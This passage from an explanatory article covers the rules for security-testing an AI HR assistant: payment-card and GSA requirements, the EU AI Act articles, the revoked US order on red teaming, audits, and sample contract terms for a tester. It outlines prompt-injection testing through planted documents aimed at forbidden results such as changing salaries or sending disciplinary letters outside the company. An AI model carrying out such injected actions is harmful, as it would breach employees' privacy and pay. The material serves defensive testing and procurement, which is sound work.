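| Payment card security rules | Firms that handle card data | A penetration test at least once a year | Whether the tester must examine what a bought-in assistant does for each role |
| GSA's testing rules | GSA, for its internet-accessible and high-impact systems | An annual penetration test | Role access in many lower-impact systems, because the annual test there involves no signing in |
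| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones | Adversarial testing of the model, with documentation | A definition of adversarial testing, and anything about a customer's roles and tools |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Makers of high-risk AI systems, once these duties apply | Testing against thresholds set in advance, and resilience to attempts by outsiders to change how the system behaves | The thresholds and the attack methods |

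Article 55 therefore doesn't help the HR assistant's company much. The model provider may have tested the model thoroughly, but it has never seen the salary tool or the disciplinary letters. Articles 9 and 15 are more relevant because they cover the finished system. Whether they apply to the HR assistant will probably depend on whether it helps make decisions about staff or only carries out HR officers' decisions. Even if they do apply, somebody still has to choose the threshold.

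The United States government promoted AI red teaming before fully defining it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times and told agencies to develop guidelines for it. Feffer and colleagues pointed out that the order's definition didn't specify which risks a red team should look for, who should take part, or how to report the results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

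Audit standards don't fill the gap either. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 27001 can ask whether the company carried out a penetration test and dealt with the findings. A company that tested only its network may satisfy the auditor even if no tester signed in to the assistant as an employee.

### What a contract can require

Because the rules leave so much open, the contract between the buyer and the supplier or tester is the most useful place to define the tests. The HR assistant's company could use terms like these:

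1. The tester carries out all 70 direct checks before any attack test. The assistant can't go live until every forbidden call fails and every permitted one works.
2. The tester then spends ten days on attacks, at least half of them with planted documents. The tester knows how the defences work and may change an attack after each refusal.
3. The report states the model version, the origin and date of any stored attacks, the forbidden results that the tester tried to achieve, the number of attempts at each, and the number of successes.
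4. If an attack changes a salary or sends a disciplinary letter outside the company, the assistant can't go live until code prevents that result. For less serious effects, the head of HR decides whether to accept the risk and signs the decision.
5. The supplier may not advertise a clean result as proof that the assistant resists prompt injection.

The ten days are based on a judgement about this company's likely attackers, and a bank might reasonably ask for forty. The direct checks don't depend on that judgement, so a buyer with little money could keep only the first term and still find out whether Aisha can read Tom's record through the tool.
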